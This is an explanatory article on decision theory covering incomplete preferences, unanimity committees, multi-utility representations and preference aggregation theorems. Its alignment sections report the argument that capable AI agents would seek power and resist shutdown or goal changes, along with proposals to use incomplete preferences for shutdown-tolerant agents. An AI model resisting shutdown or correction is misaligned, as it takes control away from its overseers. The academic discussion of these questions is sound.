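# Incomplete preferences, group agents and aggregation in decision theory and economics

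## Preferences, utility functions and the committee question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices ought to fit together. Economists and philosophers usually describe an agent by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and suppose that the agent prefers the option with the highest number on average. This description assumes that the agent can rank any two options. People often seem unable to do so, and groups have even more trouble. A couple or a board may agree that one plan is better than another but have no joint view about a third. Work on incomplete preferences concerns agents that leave some pairs of options unranked, and work on aggregation concerns when the preferences of a group's members combine into preferences that a single rational agent could have.

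Incomplete preferences and group agents overlap as subjects because an agent that doesn't rank some pairs of options can behave just like a committee whose members disagree. For this reason, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have drawn on both. They disagree about whether an advanced AI system is better modelled as one utility maximizer or as a committee.

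### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The central result comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, and concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of sausage pizza and a 30% chance of cheese. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome a 100% chance.

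Let p ≽ q mean that the agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q, that is, finds p at least as good. The agent strictly prefers p to q, in symbols p ≻ q, when p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not. It is indifferent, p ∼ q, when both hold. The expression αp + (1 − α)r stands for a lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise. The four axioms are then:

- Completeness: for all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
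- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r, for every r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. No prize is so good or so bad that its mere possibility outweighs everything else.

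By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x in lottery p. Such an agent is an expected utility maximizer. The label describes the pattern of its preferences, and the agent need not calculate anything.

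The construction of a utility function relies on completeness from the start. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good as that outcome. A diner who ranks sausage pizza highest and cheese lowest, and who is indifferent between a sure pepperoni pizza and a coin flip between sausage and cheese, has utility ½ for pepperoni. Without completeness, there may be no such gamble. The diner might prefer the gamble when the chance of sausage is above 60%, prefer the pepperoni when it is below 40%, and have no ranking in between.

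The endpoints 0 and 1 are a convention, like the zero and the degree on a thermometer. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. So a utility of 3 for one person and a utility of 3 for another have no common unit without a further assumption.

Small changes to the wording of the axioms matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states independence only for weak preference, so that if q is at least as good as p, it remains so after both are mixed with the same third lottery. Suppose sausage and cheese are the only outcomes, and a diner is indifferent between all lotteries with some chance of sausage but prefers any of them to certain cheese. This diner satisfies the weak version and the other three axioms, yet no expected utility function fits these preferences, because expected utility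 would have to fall as the chance of sausage falls. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025), a treatment of the theorem for the proof checker Lean 4, uses the strict version of independence, but its continuity axiom also covers the case where p and q are the same lottery. Some mixture of p with something worse would then have to be better than p itself, which independence rules out, so only an agent indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all of Li's axioms.

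### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness is a substantive assumption because an agent that prefers neither of two options is not always indifferent between them. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it weakly prefers neither to the other. Improving one option slightly distinguishes a gap from indifference, since an indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a gap may still prefer neither.

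Most people have no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Adding an eleventh bill to one pot makes them prefer it, so they were originally indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither. They would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but they might still not prefer it to the album, in which case they were not indifferent between the egg and the album.

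Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with the dollar A+. If the chooser were indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity A+ ≻ A would imply A+ ≻ B. The chooser does not prefer A+ to B, so they are not indifferent between A and B. Since they do not strictly prefer either one, none of the three relations that completeness allows holds between A and B. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) says this attitude may be turbulent, a "tortured ambivalence" that persists when either option is slightly improved.

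In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) includes insensitivity to slight changes in the options in the definition of a preferential gap. If any slight worsening of either option would break a gap, one could call it indifference and lose nothing of practical importance. The distinction between gaps and indifference matters only because some gaps persist when an option gets slightly better or worse.

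Whether anyone has such gaps depends partly on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, preferences are dispositions to choose, so they are complete because a person who must choose will choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains choices, which leaves completeness open to doubt. Two investment portfolios may be easy to compare, but it is much less clear that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many theorists therefore allow gaps in a person's preferences as long as there is some way to fill them without violating the other requirements.

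The choice of view affects how choice data should be interpreted. Someone who must take either the egg or the album will pick one, but this doesn't show that they prefer it or that they value the two equally. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this criticism of the preference data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply the data generally have to name a favourite and cannot report that two answers are incomparable.

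### A committee of two

A committee can have incomplete preferences even when none of its members is undecided. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) show this in *Why Not Subagents?* with a committee of themselves, John and David, who must share one pizza. Each has a complete ranking and a utility function.

| Topping | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
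| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Two agents start with a pizza and receive a few offers, three in the original example, to exchange it for another chosen at random. If both prefer the new topping, they swap. Otherwise, one of them vetoes the exchange and they keep what they have. They are a unanimity committee, a group that changes its current holding only if no member objects.

David and John both rank cheese last and sausage first. Both also prefer pepperoni to mushroom (2 against 1 for David, 3 against 2 for John), so the committee will trade mushroom for pepperoni. The committee will not trade mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy, or anchovy for either of them, because David likes anchovy more than both and John likes it less than both.

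The topping they end up with can therefore depend on the order of the offers. Suppose they start with cheese. If they are offered anchovy first and then pepperoni, they finish with anchovy, because David blocks the second swap. If pepperoni is offered first, they finish with pepperoni, because John blocks the swap to anchovy.

One might try to describe the committee with a single utility function by reading each standoff as a tie. Then:

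- u(mushroom) = u(anchovy), since the committee prefers neither;
- u(anchovy) = u(pepperoni), for the same reason;
- hence u(mushroom) = u(pepperoni).

But the committee strictly prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so u(pepperoni) must be greater than u(mushroom), and no function can satisfy both conditions. As in the example of the egg and the album, replacing one option with a better one, here mushroom with pepperoni, does not settle the comparison with anchovy.

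The same contradiction arises whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. They also argue that if the pattern never occurs in a finite set of options, a utility function can treat every missing preference as a tie without contradiction. Such an agent is for practical purposes an ordinary maximizer, which fits Gustafsson's point about gaps that any small change would break.

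In an earlier post, *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth defined a looser, "weak" utility function, which agrees with every preference the agent has and orders the remaining pairs arbitrarily. For the pizza committee, three strict rankings of the middle toppings qualify. From worst to best, they are anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni (John's ranking); mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy (David's); and mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni (neither's). But a maximizer with any of these rankings would make some swap that the committee refuses. Wentworth pointed out that using a weak function means treating the missing preference as a hidden fact still to be discovered, when the committee is actually disposed to keep whatever it has.

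### Why alignment researchers care

A common argument in AI safety starts from the premise that an agent whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory is liable to follow a dominated plan, meaning one whose result it likes less than that of another available plan. The argument continues that sufficiently capable agents will not do this, so they will be expected utility maximizers. People who accept the argument often predict that such agents will seek power and resources, and will resist being switched off or having their goals changed. Critics have focused on the first premise, which does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem because the theorem does not mention dominated plans.

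*Why Subagents?* proposed the unanimity committee as an alternative model of a capable agent. Wentworth argued that an agent with circular preferences provably wastes resources, because it will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. A committee whose members each have a veto avoids such cycles, yet it need not have a utility function. His main example was a financial market. Traders exploit any obvious inefficiency, but the market as a whole has no utility function in general, because its behaviour depends on the distribution of wealth among traders, which changes with the history of trades. He proposed that a committee of utility maximizers could replace the single maximizer in many models, including models of the human mind. His argument covered only choices between certain outcomes. He conjectured that it could be extended to choices between lotteries, which the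 von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem addresses.

Four years later, Wentworth had changed his mind. He and Lorell argued that John and David would both gain by committing in advance to a more complete ranking, so a committee of this kind tends to become a single maximizer. They returned to the question because Elliott Thornley had proposed deliberately using incomplete preferences to build agents that do not resist shutdown. If such agents tend to complete their preferences, a safety property that depends on incompleteness will not last.

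Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, provide some indirect evidence about current systems. They studied the choices of seven language models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than a single utility function. A mixture of rankings differs from a committee with vetoes. The models' choices can be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, but committee members with consistent rankings can never unanimously agree to all three preferences.

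### What each kind of evidence can show

Some of the confusion in this debate comes from treating a representation theorem as an argument about losses. A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described in a certain mathematical form. John's preferences obey the four axioms, so a utility function can describe them, but no utility function can describe the committee's preferences because they violate completeness. The theorem doesn't show that an agent should obey the axioms or will come to obey them. Other axioms lead to other descriptions, and *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) developed a parallel theory for agents with incomplete preferences. Later theorists showed when an incomplete ranking can be read as the ranking on which a set of utility functions all agree.

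An aggregation theorem starts from the members' preferences and limits what the group's preferences can be. A typical premise is the Pareto condition, under which the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does. In the best-known result, by the economist John Harsanyi, the group's utility function can be written as a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This result assumes that the group satisfies the four axioms, and the pizza committee does not satisfy them.

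To find out whether gaps in its preferences leave an agent worse off, one has to follow it through a series of choices. The standard device is the money pump, a sequence of offers, known in advance, in which an agent following its preferences pays for what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. The argument needs premises about how a rational agent chooses at each step as well as about its preferences. For Gustafsson, one possible case is enough to show that the preferences are irrational, however unlikely anyone is to meet the pump. For a forecast about AI systems, the likelihood matters a good deal. An agent that never meets the pump loses nothing to it, so such losses would neither give its designers a reason to remove the gap nor cause training to remove it.

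Experiments that let people decline to choose, put off a decision or keep what they already have can indicate how common preference gaps are, and whether people with gaps cling to their current holding as John and David do. They cannot show that having gaps is rational, however many subjects have them. Watching people choose is also not enough to detect a gap. An experimenter who sees someone take the egg over the album learns nothing about whether that person has a gap until the dollar is offered too.

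## Representation theorems and experiments on incomplete preferences

Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He thought other axioms also misdescribe real people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to be. It covers some hypothetical choices that a person will never face, and some that are too complicated for anyone to have an honest view about. People may also have only rough preferences, while the standard construction of a utility function needs the exact probability at which a person is indifferent between two options. For example, someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, and be unwilling to name the chance of coffee at which the lottery and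 the cocoa are equally good.

Aumann showed that a weaker kind of utility function survives without completeness. With finitely many outcomes, if preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition, there is a function u such that:

- if p ≻ q, then Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x);
- if p ∼ q, then Σ p(x)u(x) = Σ q(x)u(x).

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, unlike in Aumann's, the converse implications also hold, so anyone who knows u knows the preferences. Adding David's and John's utilities for each pizza gives 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage. Any swap that both of them want raises this total, so the total is a utility function in Aumann's sense. But it also ranks pepperoni above anchovy, which the committee does not. Someone who had only the five totals could not tell which rankings were the committee's.

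In 1964 Aumann published a correction because Theorem B of the original paper was false as stated and Theorem C needed a corresponding change. Theorem B holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as David's and John's expected utilities do for the pizza committee. It also holds under a stronger version of the paper's continuity condition.

### Bewley's theory: one agent, many probabilities

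Aumann's lotteries have known probabilities. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped completeness from a theory of choice where the agent has to supply its own probabilities. He wanted to make precise the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the chances are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The agent chooses among acts, which determine what it gets in each possible state of the world. It has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and it prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

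Suppose an agent's utility is linear in money, and it thinks the probability π of some event lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet that wins 10 if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't has expected value 20π − 10. Not betting is worth 0.

| Bet | Value if π = 0.4 | Value if π = 0.6 | Preferred to not betting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 10 if the event happens, lose 10 if not | −2 | +2 | No |
| Lose 10 if the event happens, win 10 if not | +2 | −2 | No |
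| Win 11 if the event happens, lose 9 if not | −1 | +3 | No |
| Win 15 if the event happens, lose 5 if not | +3 | +7 | Yes |

An agent with a single probability would prefer one of the first two bets to not betting, unless that probability was exactly 0.5. In that case it would be indifferent between each of those bets and not betting, and would prefer the third bet, which pays one unit of money more than the first in both states. Bewley's agent does not prefer any of the three bets to not betting, so it has a preferential gap.

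So far the theory leaves open what the agent does when it has no preference. Bewley therefore added an inertia assumption, that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. An agent that starts with no bet declines the first three bets in the table and accepts the fourth. If it had started with the first bet, it would have kept it, because not betting is no better under at least one of its probabilities. In *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version, Bewley defined inertia more precisely in three ways and defended it as rational.

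The wider the agent's range of probabilities, the more often it keeps the status quo. If the range is only 0.49 to 0.51, the third bet is worth between 0.8 and 1.2, so the agent takes it. Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, connected such ranges to ordinary statistics. For a standard regression model, he found sets of starting probabilities for which the resulting estimates form a set with the same properties as a confidence region.

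But inertia doesn't settle every choice. If the agent is offered the fourth bet and its mirror image, which wins 15 if the event does not happen and loses 5 if it does, the agent prefers each bet to not betting but has no preference between them. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, lists possible extra rules for such cases, including picking some midpoint.

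### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves suggested that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied the theory, in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2004. They showed that preferences over lotteries satisfy independence and a fairly strong continuity condition, along with transitivity, if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

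p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

This is a multi-utility representation. It covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones (the theorem assumes that the outcomes form a compact metric space). Unlike Aumann's single function, the set U fully determines the preferences, including which pairs the agent leaves unranked.

The proof is easiest to picture with finitely many outcomes. By independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on the difference between the two lotteries. If moving a 10% chance from cheese to pepperoni is an improvement, it is an improvement whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. Scaling an improvement up or down, or adding two together, gives another improvement, so improvements form a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its own boundary. For any change outside the cone, there is a flat surface with that change on one side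 and the whole cone on the other. Each such surface corresponds to a utility function for which every improvement never lowers expected utility but the change in question does. The set of all these functions is U. If preferences are complete, then for every change either it or its reverse is in the cone, so the cone fills at least half the space and a single utility function is enough. Nau (2006) used the same geometry for acts in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*.

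The set U is not unique. In a 2002 version of the paper, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed cone once all constant functions are added to each. Suppose the pizza committee gains a third member whose utility for each pizza is the average of David's and John's. This member never objects to a change that the other two accept, so the committee's preferences over lotteries stay the same. Adding up the functions in U with suitable weights also gives a utility function of Aumann's kind, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's stronger continuity condition guarantees that one exists even for many infinite sets of outcomes.

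Bewley's agent is unsure how likely outcomes are, whereas an agent with several utility functions is unsure how good they are. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls these indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. Someone torn between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album knows what is in each box and is indecisive in tastes. Someone who declines both sides of a bet on next year's inflation may be clear about the value of money and indecisive only in beliefs. An agent can be indecisive in both, and Nau represents such an agent by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function.

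### The committee reading

Each function in U can be thought of as a committee member with a veto. A simpler result supports the same reading when there are finitely many options and no lotteries. Any partial order (a ranking that is free of cycles but may leave pairs unranked) consists of exactly the preferences shared by every member of some set of complete rankings. For each unranked pair x and y, there is a complete ranking that preserves all the agent's preferences and puts x above y, and another that preserves them and puts y above x. Together, the rankings chosen this way for all the unranked pairs agree on the original preferences and on nothing else.

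The order dimension of a preference is the smallest number of rankings needed to represent it. For the five pizzas it is two, since David's and John's rankings are enough and no single ranking can leave pepperoni and anchovy uncompared. Some preferences need more, such as those of a diner who always prefers extra toppings but has no preference between two pizzas if each has a topping the other lacks. With mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy available, this diner doesn't rank mushroom alone against pepperoni with anchovy, so some member of the committee must put mushroom alone higher. Similarly, some member must put pepperoni alone above mushroom with anchovy. If one member did both, their ranking would be circular, with mushroom above pepperoni with anchovy, which is above pepperoni, which is above mushroom with anchovy, which is above mushroom. By the same argument, a third member must put anchovy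 alone above mushroom with pepperoni, so the committee needs three members.

Wentworth's original argument relied on order dimension. The multi-utility theorem provides the corresponding representation for lotteries, but it does not show that an agent with this representation avoids losses. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he said his earlier claim was that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be *viewed* as a market or committee of utility maximizers.

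Saying that a system can be viewed as a committee is a weaker claim than many readers took it to be. People who describe the human mind as a collection of subagents usually mean that its parts have wants of their own and negotiate with one another. If incomplete preferences without cycles are enough to make the mind a committee, one could worry that calling it one adds nothing. Wentworth replied that the absence of cycles is a serious constraint, which most possible patterns of behaviour violate. On whether the parts exist, he argued that a real committee can change its members in all sorts of ways without ever producing cycles, whereas most small changes to a different kind of system would introduce them, so committees should be easier for evolution to improve. He conjectured that committee-like behaviour will generally not evolve without a committee-like structure. He also agreed that his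 argument depends mostly on the veto rule rather than on the subagents.

This hypothesis about how agents develop needs evidence about how actual agents work internally. The theorems can't provide it, because the same preferences could come from a committee of two, a committee of a hundred, or a single person who can't decide how much a wedding album matters.

### Opaque sweetening

The multi-utility rule gives a surprising answer in a case popularized by Hare. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box.

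| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg | Album |
| Right box | Album and a dollar | Egg and a dollar |

Both boxes offer an even chance of egg or album, but only the right-hand box comes with a dollar. Every utility function that values the extra dollar therefore gives the right-hand box a higher expected utility, so the multi-utility rule requires the agent to prefer it. Yet if the coin landed heads, the agent does not prefer the album and a dollar to the egg, and if it landed tails, the agent does not prefer the egg and a dollar to the album. The agent knows in advance that, however the coin landed, it would not prefer what is in the right-hand box.

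This is not so strange for an actual committee. If one member loves the egg and the other loves the album, both will vote for the right-hand box before they learn how the coin landed, and one will object afterwards. It is harder to say what a single undecided person should do.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, found a related conflict. Under his Negative Dominance axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Suppose a consumer would like one more apple and one more orange, but has no preference between keeping their current fruit and trading two of either fruit for four of the other. A coin toss between the two trades yields, on average, one extra apple and one extra orange. If the consumer values each fruit linearly, every utility function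 in a suitable set gives the coin toss a higher expected utility than keeping the current fruit. But the coin toss results in only one of the trades, and the consumer prefers neither to their current fruit, so preferring the coin toss violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman proved that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when there are enough outcomes of this kind, and he developed a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. Weakening independence is a major sacrifice, because it means giving up multi-utility representations, all of which imply independence. Negative Dominance doesn't rule out preferring the box with the dollar, since the egg with a dollar is better than the egg alone.

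Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the dollar. They consider the argument that you may defer to your better-informed self, who would not prefer the right-hand box. Such deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if a coin lands heads and another pays a dollar if it lands tails. You know you will prefer one ticket once you see how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent between them now.

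Their positive argument concerns whether an agent should care which side of the coin brings the egg and which the album. They introduce a third outcome, poison, that is worse than both in every respect. Since there is no difficulty in comparing the egg with poison, the agent should not care which of two equally likely states brings the egg and which the poison. The same goes for the album and poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

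| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Egg | Album | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Album | Egg |
| Gamble 3 | Album | Poison | Egg |
| Gamble 4 | Album | Egg | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison with the egg or the album, so the agent is indifferent between them. By transitivity, it is indifferent between the first and the fourth. Both give poison in state 3, and by the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore states where two gambles have the same result. So it must be indifferent between getting the egg in one of the remaining states and the album in the other, and getting the reverse. It should therefore not mind if someone swaps the egg and album in the left-hand box. After the swap, the right-hand box is better by a dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails.

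I have found no comparable derivation for the opposing view, but the argument depends on the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom that Lederman gives up. Francis and Gustafsson offer an example against Negative Dominance itself. A job pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The job offers more pay and more vacation than the average of the two packages, so someone who values both linearly would presumably prefer it to the coin toss, even if they had no preference between it and either package. Someone persuaded by Lederman's example will probably resist this one too.

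Those who reject the dollar also face a problem with transitivity. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse.

### Telling a gap from indifference

Cettolin and Riedl (2016), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, looked for evidence of incomplete preferences under uncertainty because the theory was much more developed than the evidence. They reported evidence of incompleteness that arises because subjects have several probabilities in mind for an ambiguous event, as in Bewley's theory.

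Bewley's theory suggests how an experiment could tell a gap in preferences from indifference by raising the chance of winning instead of adding a dollar. Suppose a subject chooses between $10 if an ambiguous event happens and a lottery that pays $10 with a known chance. A subject who assigns the event a single probability is indifferent when the known chance equals that probability and has a preference at every other chance. If the subject's probabilities run from 40% to 60%, there is a gap at every known chance between those two. Someone who sincerely reports no preference at both 45% and 55% can't be indifferent both times, since they would rather have a 55% chance of the money than a 45% chance.

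Refusing to bet is much weaker evidence of incomplete preferences. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule under which an agent with many probabilities ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* compares this rule with Bewley's and notes that the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule yields complete preferences. An agent that follows it also declines both sides of the even bet for 10, because each side is worth −2 at worst and not betting is worth 0. The two theories predict different behaviour if the agent already holds the bet. A Gilboa–Schmeidler agent would pay up to 2 to get rid of it, while Bewley's agent would keep it unless someone paid it at least 2 to give it up.

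However, a subject who keeps the bet may still have complete preferences if those preferences depend on what the subject currently owns. A subject who is willing to let a coin decide may also have complete preferences. Under the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, with the same range of probabilities, a prize of 10 if the event happens is worth 4, and so is a prize of 10 if it doesn't. A coin toss between the two is worth 5, because it gives an even chance of the prize whether or not the event happens. An agent who follows this rule would therefore pay for the coin toss, even though the agent's preferences are complete.

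Choices between incomparable options are even harder to interpret. Bewley held that preferences explain only some behaviour, so a person who picks erratically between two incomparable acts is not acting against any preference. On this view, a subject who takes the ambiguous bet on Monday and the lottery on Tuesday may have a gap in their preferences, but may also have changed their mind or made a mistake. Asking again with a slightly better lottery can't show whether the subject would still have no preference after another hour's thought.

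## Aggregation theorems: when does a group have a utility function?

A committee can also decide by majority vote instead of giving every member a veto. Suppose David and John invite a friend, Ruth, and the three vote on which pizza to order. The shop has run out of cheese and sausage, and they rank the remaining pizzas as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
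| John | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Ruth | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

Suppose David, John and Ruth vote on pizza toppings. David and John prefer pepperoni to mushroom, John and Ruth prefer mushroom to anchovy, and David and Ruth prefer anchovy to pepperoni. Each person's own ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

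### Arrow's theorem and the veto

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered procedures that take in the members' rankings and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
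- Social ordering: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how the members rank x and y.

No procedure meets all five conditions when a group has finitely many members and at least three options. Majority voting among the three diners meets all of them except social ordering.

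The theorem concerns procedures that must work for any tastes the members might have, so it doesn't show that a particular group lacks a utility function. If Ruth had John's tastes, majority voting would reproduce John's ranking. The procedure also uses only rankings, so it can't take account of how much a member cares. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, repeat an example in which four of five children prefer x to y because x gives them 1001 toys each instead of 1000, while the fifth child dies under x and recovers under y. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group's ranking of x and y can depend only on the four-to-one split.

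Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept Arrow's other conditions and dropped only the requirement that the group's ranking be complete. The result is an oligarchy, a set of members with two powers. If all of them strictly prefer x to y, so does the group. If any one of them strictly prefers x to y, the group does not rank y at least as high as x. The group therefore leaves a pair unranked when two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences over it.

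The proof uses the smallest set of members whose unanimous preferences always prevail. Suppose that some members of this set prefer x to y, but the group finds y at least as good as x. Now add an option z that those members rank between x and y, the rest of the set ranks below both, and everyone outside the set ranks above both. The whole set prefers x to z, so the group does too, and by transitivity the group prefers y to z. But only the rest of the set prefers y to z. By a lemma also used for Arrow's theorem, a subset that prevails once against everyone else's opposition always prevails, so the original set was not the smallest.

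An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship, but if the procedure must treat members alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone. Weymark showed that with this requirement and a slightly stronger Pareto condition, the only possible rule is that the group weakly prefers x to y exactly when every member does. This is the ranking of the unanimity committee. Its veto follows from fairly ordinary conditions once the group may have preferential gaps, although what the committee does when it is stuck still needs a separate assumption, such as Bewley's inertia. Allan Gibbard had earlier found a similar oligarchy by keeping completeness and requiring only strict preferences to be transitive. His rule treats disagreements among the oligarchs as ties, which leads to the same contradiction as treating David and John's standoffs as ties.

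Groups can be inconsistent in their judgments as well as their preferences. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only the first premise, a second accepts only the second, and a third accepts both. Only the third finds the defendant liable, so a court that decides each question by majority vote accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any consistent judgments from the members, treats the members alike and applies the same rule to every proposition. If the court asserted only what all three judges accept, it would stay consistent but reach no judgment on any of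 the three questions.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi started from stronger assumptions about the group and reached a positive result. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it precisely. Suppose that every member and the group itself are expected utility maximizers over the same lotteries. Then the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, if and only if

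u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where u₀ is the group's utility function, the weights θ are zero or positive, and γ is a constant. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, the formula still holds, but some weights may be negative.

The pizza example shows why the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Take a lottery with a 5/8 chance of pepperoni and a 3/8 chance of cheese, and another with a 7/8 chance of mushroom and a 1/8 chance of anchovy. Both are worth 1.25 to David and 1.875 to John, so the group must be indifferent between them. If the group gives cheese a utility of 0, then 5/8 of its utility for pepperoni must equal 7/8 of its utility for mushroom plus 1/8 of its utility for anchovy. A similar comparison fixes its utility for sausage. That leaves only two numbers the group can choose freely, which amounts to choosing a weight for each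 member. In general, because the group must be indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility depends only on theirs. Expected utility makes that dependence linear, and the Pareto condition rules out negative weights.

Let David's weight be w and John's 1 − w. The group's utility is then 2 − w for mushroom, 3 − w for pepperoni and 1 + 2w for anchovy. Sausage is always best and cheese always worst.

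| David's weight | Order of the middle toppings, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Above 2/3 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |

These are the three rankings that Wentworth's weak utility functions allowed, and each settles a comparison that the committee had left open. Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to settle that comparison, because it assumes that the group is an expected utility maximizer.

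The theorem doesn't determine the weights either. Even the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 depend on the units. Doubling all of David's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged but moves the thresholds to 1/5 and 1/2. Peitler and Schlag fix the weights with further axioms that treat members alike and limit which options outside the menu can matter. One of their rules sets each member's worst possible option to 0 and best to 1, then adds the members' utilities. Since David's and John's utilities both run from 0 to 4 across the five pizzas, this rule gives them equal weight and ranks pepperoni above anchovy. A second rule rescales utilities to the current menu. With only pepperoni and anchovy on offer, each diner's favourite gets 1 and the other pizza 0, so the two pizzas tie. Under this rule, however, removing pizzas nobody was going to order can change the group's preference.

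### Fair lotteries and dividing a cake

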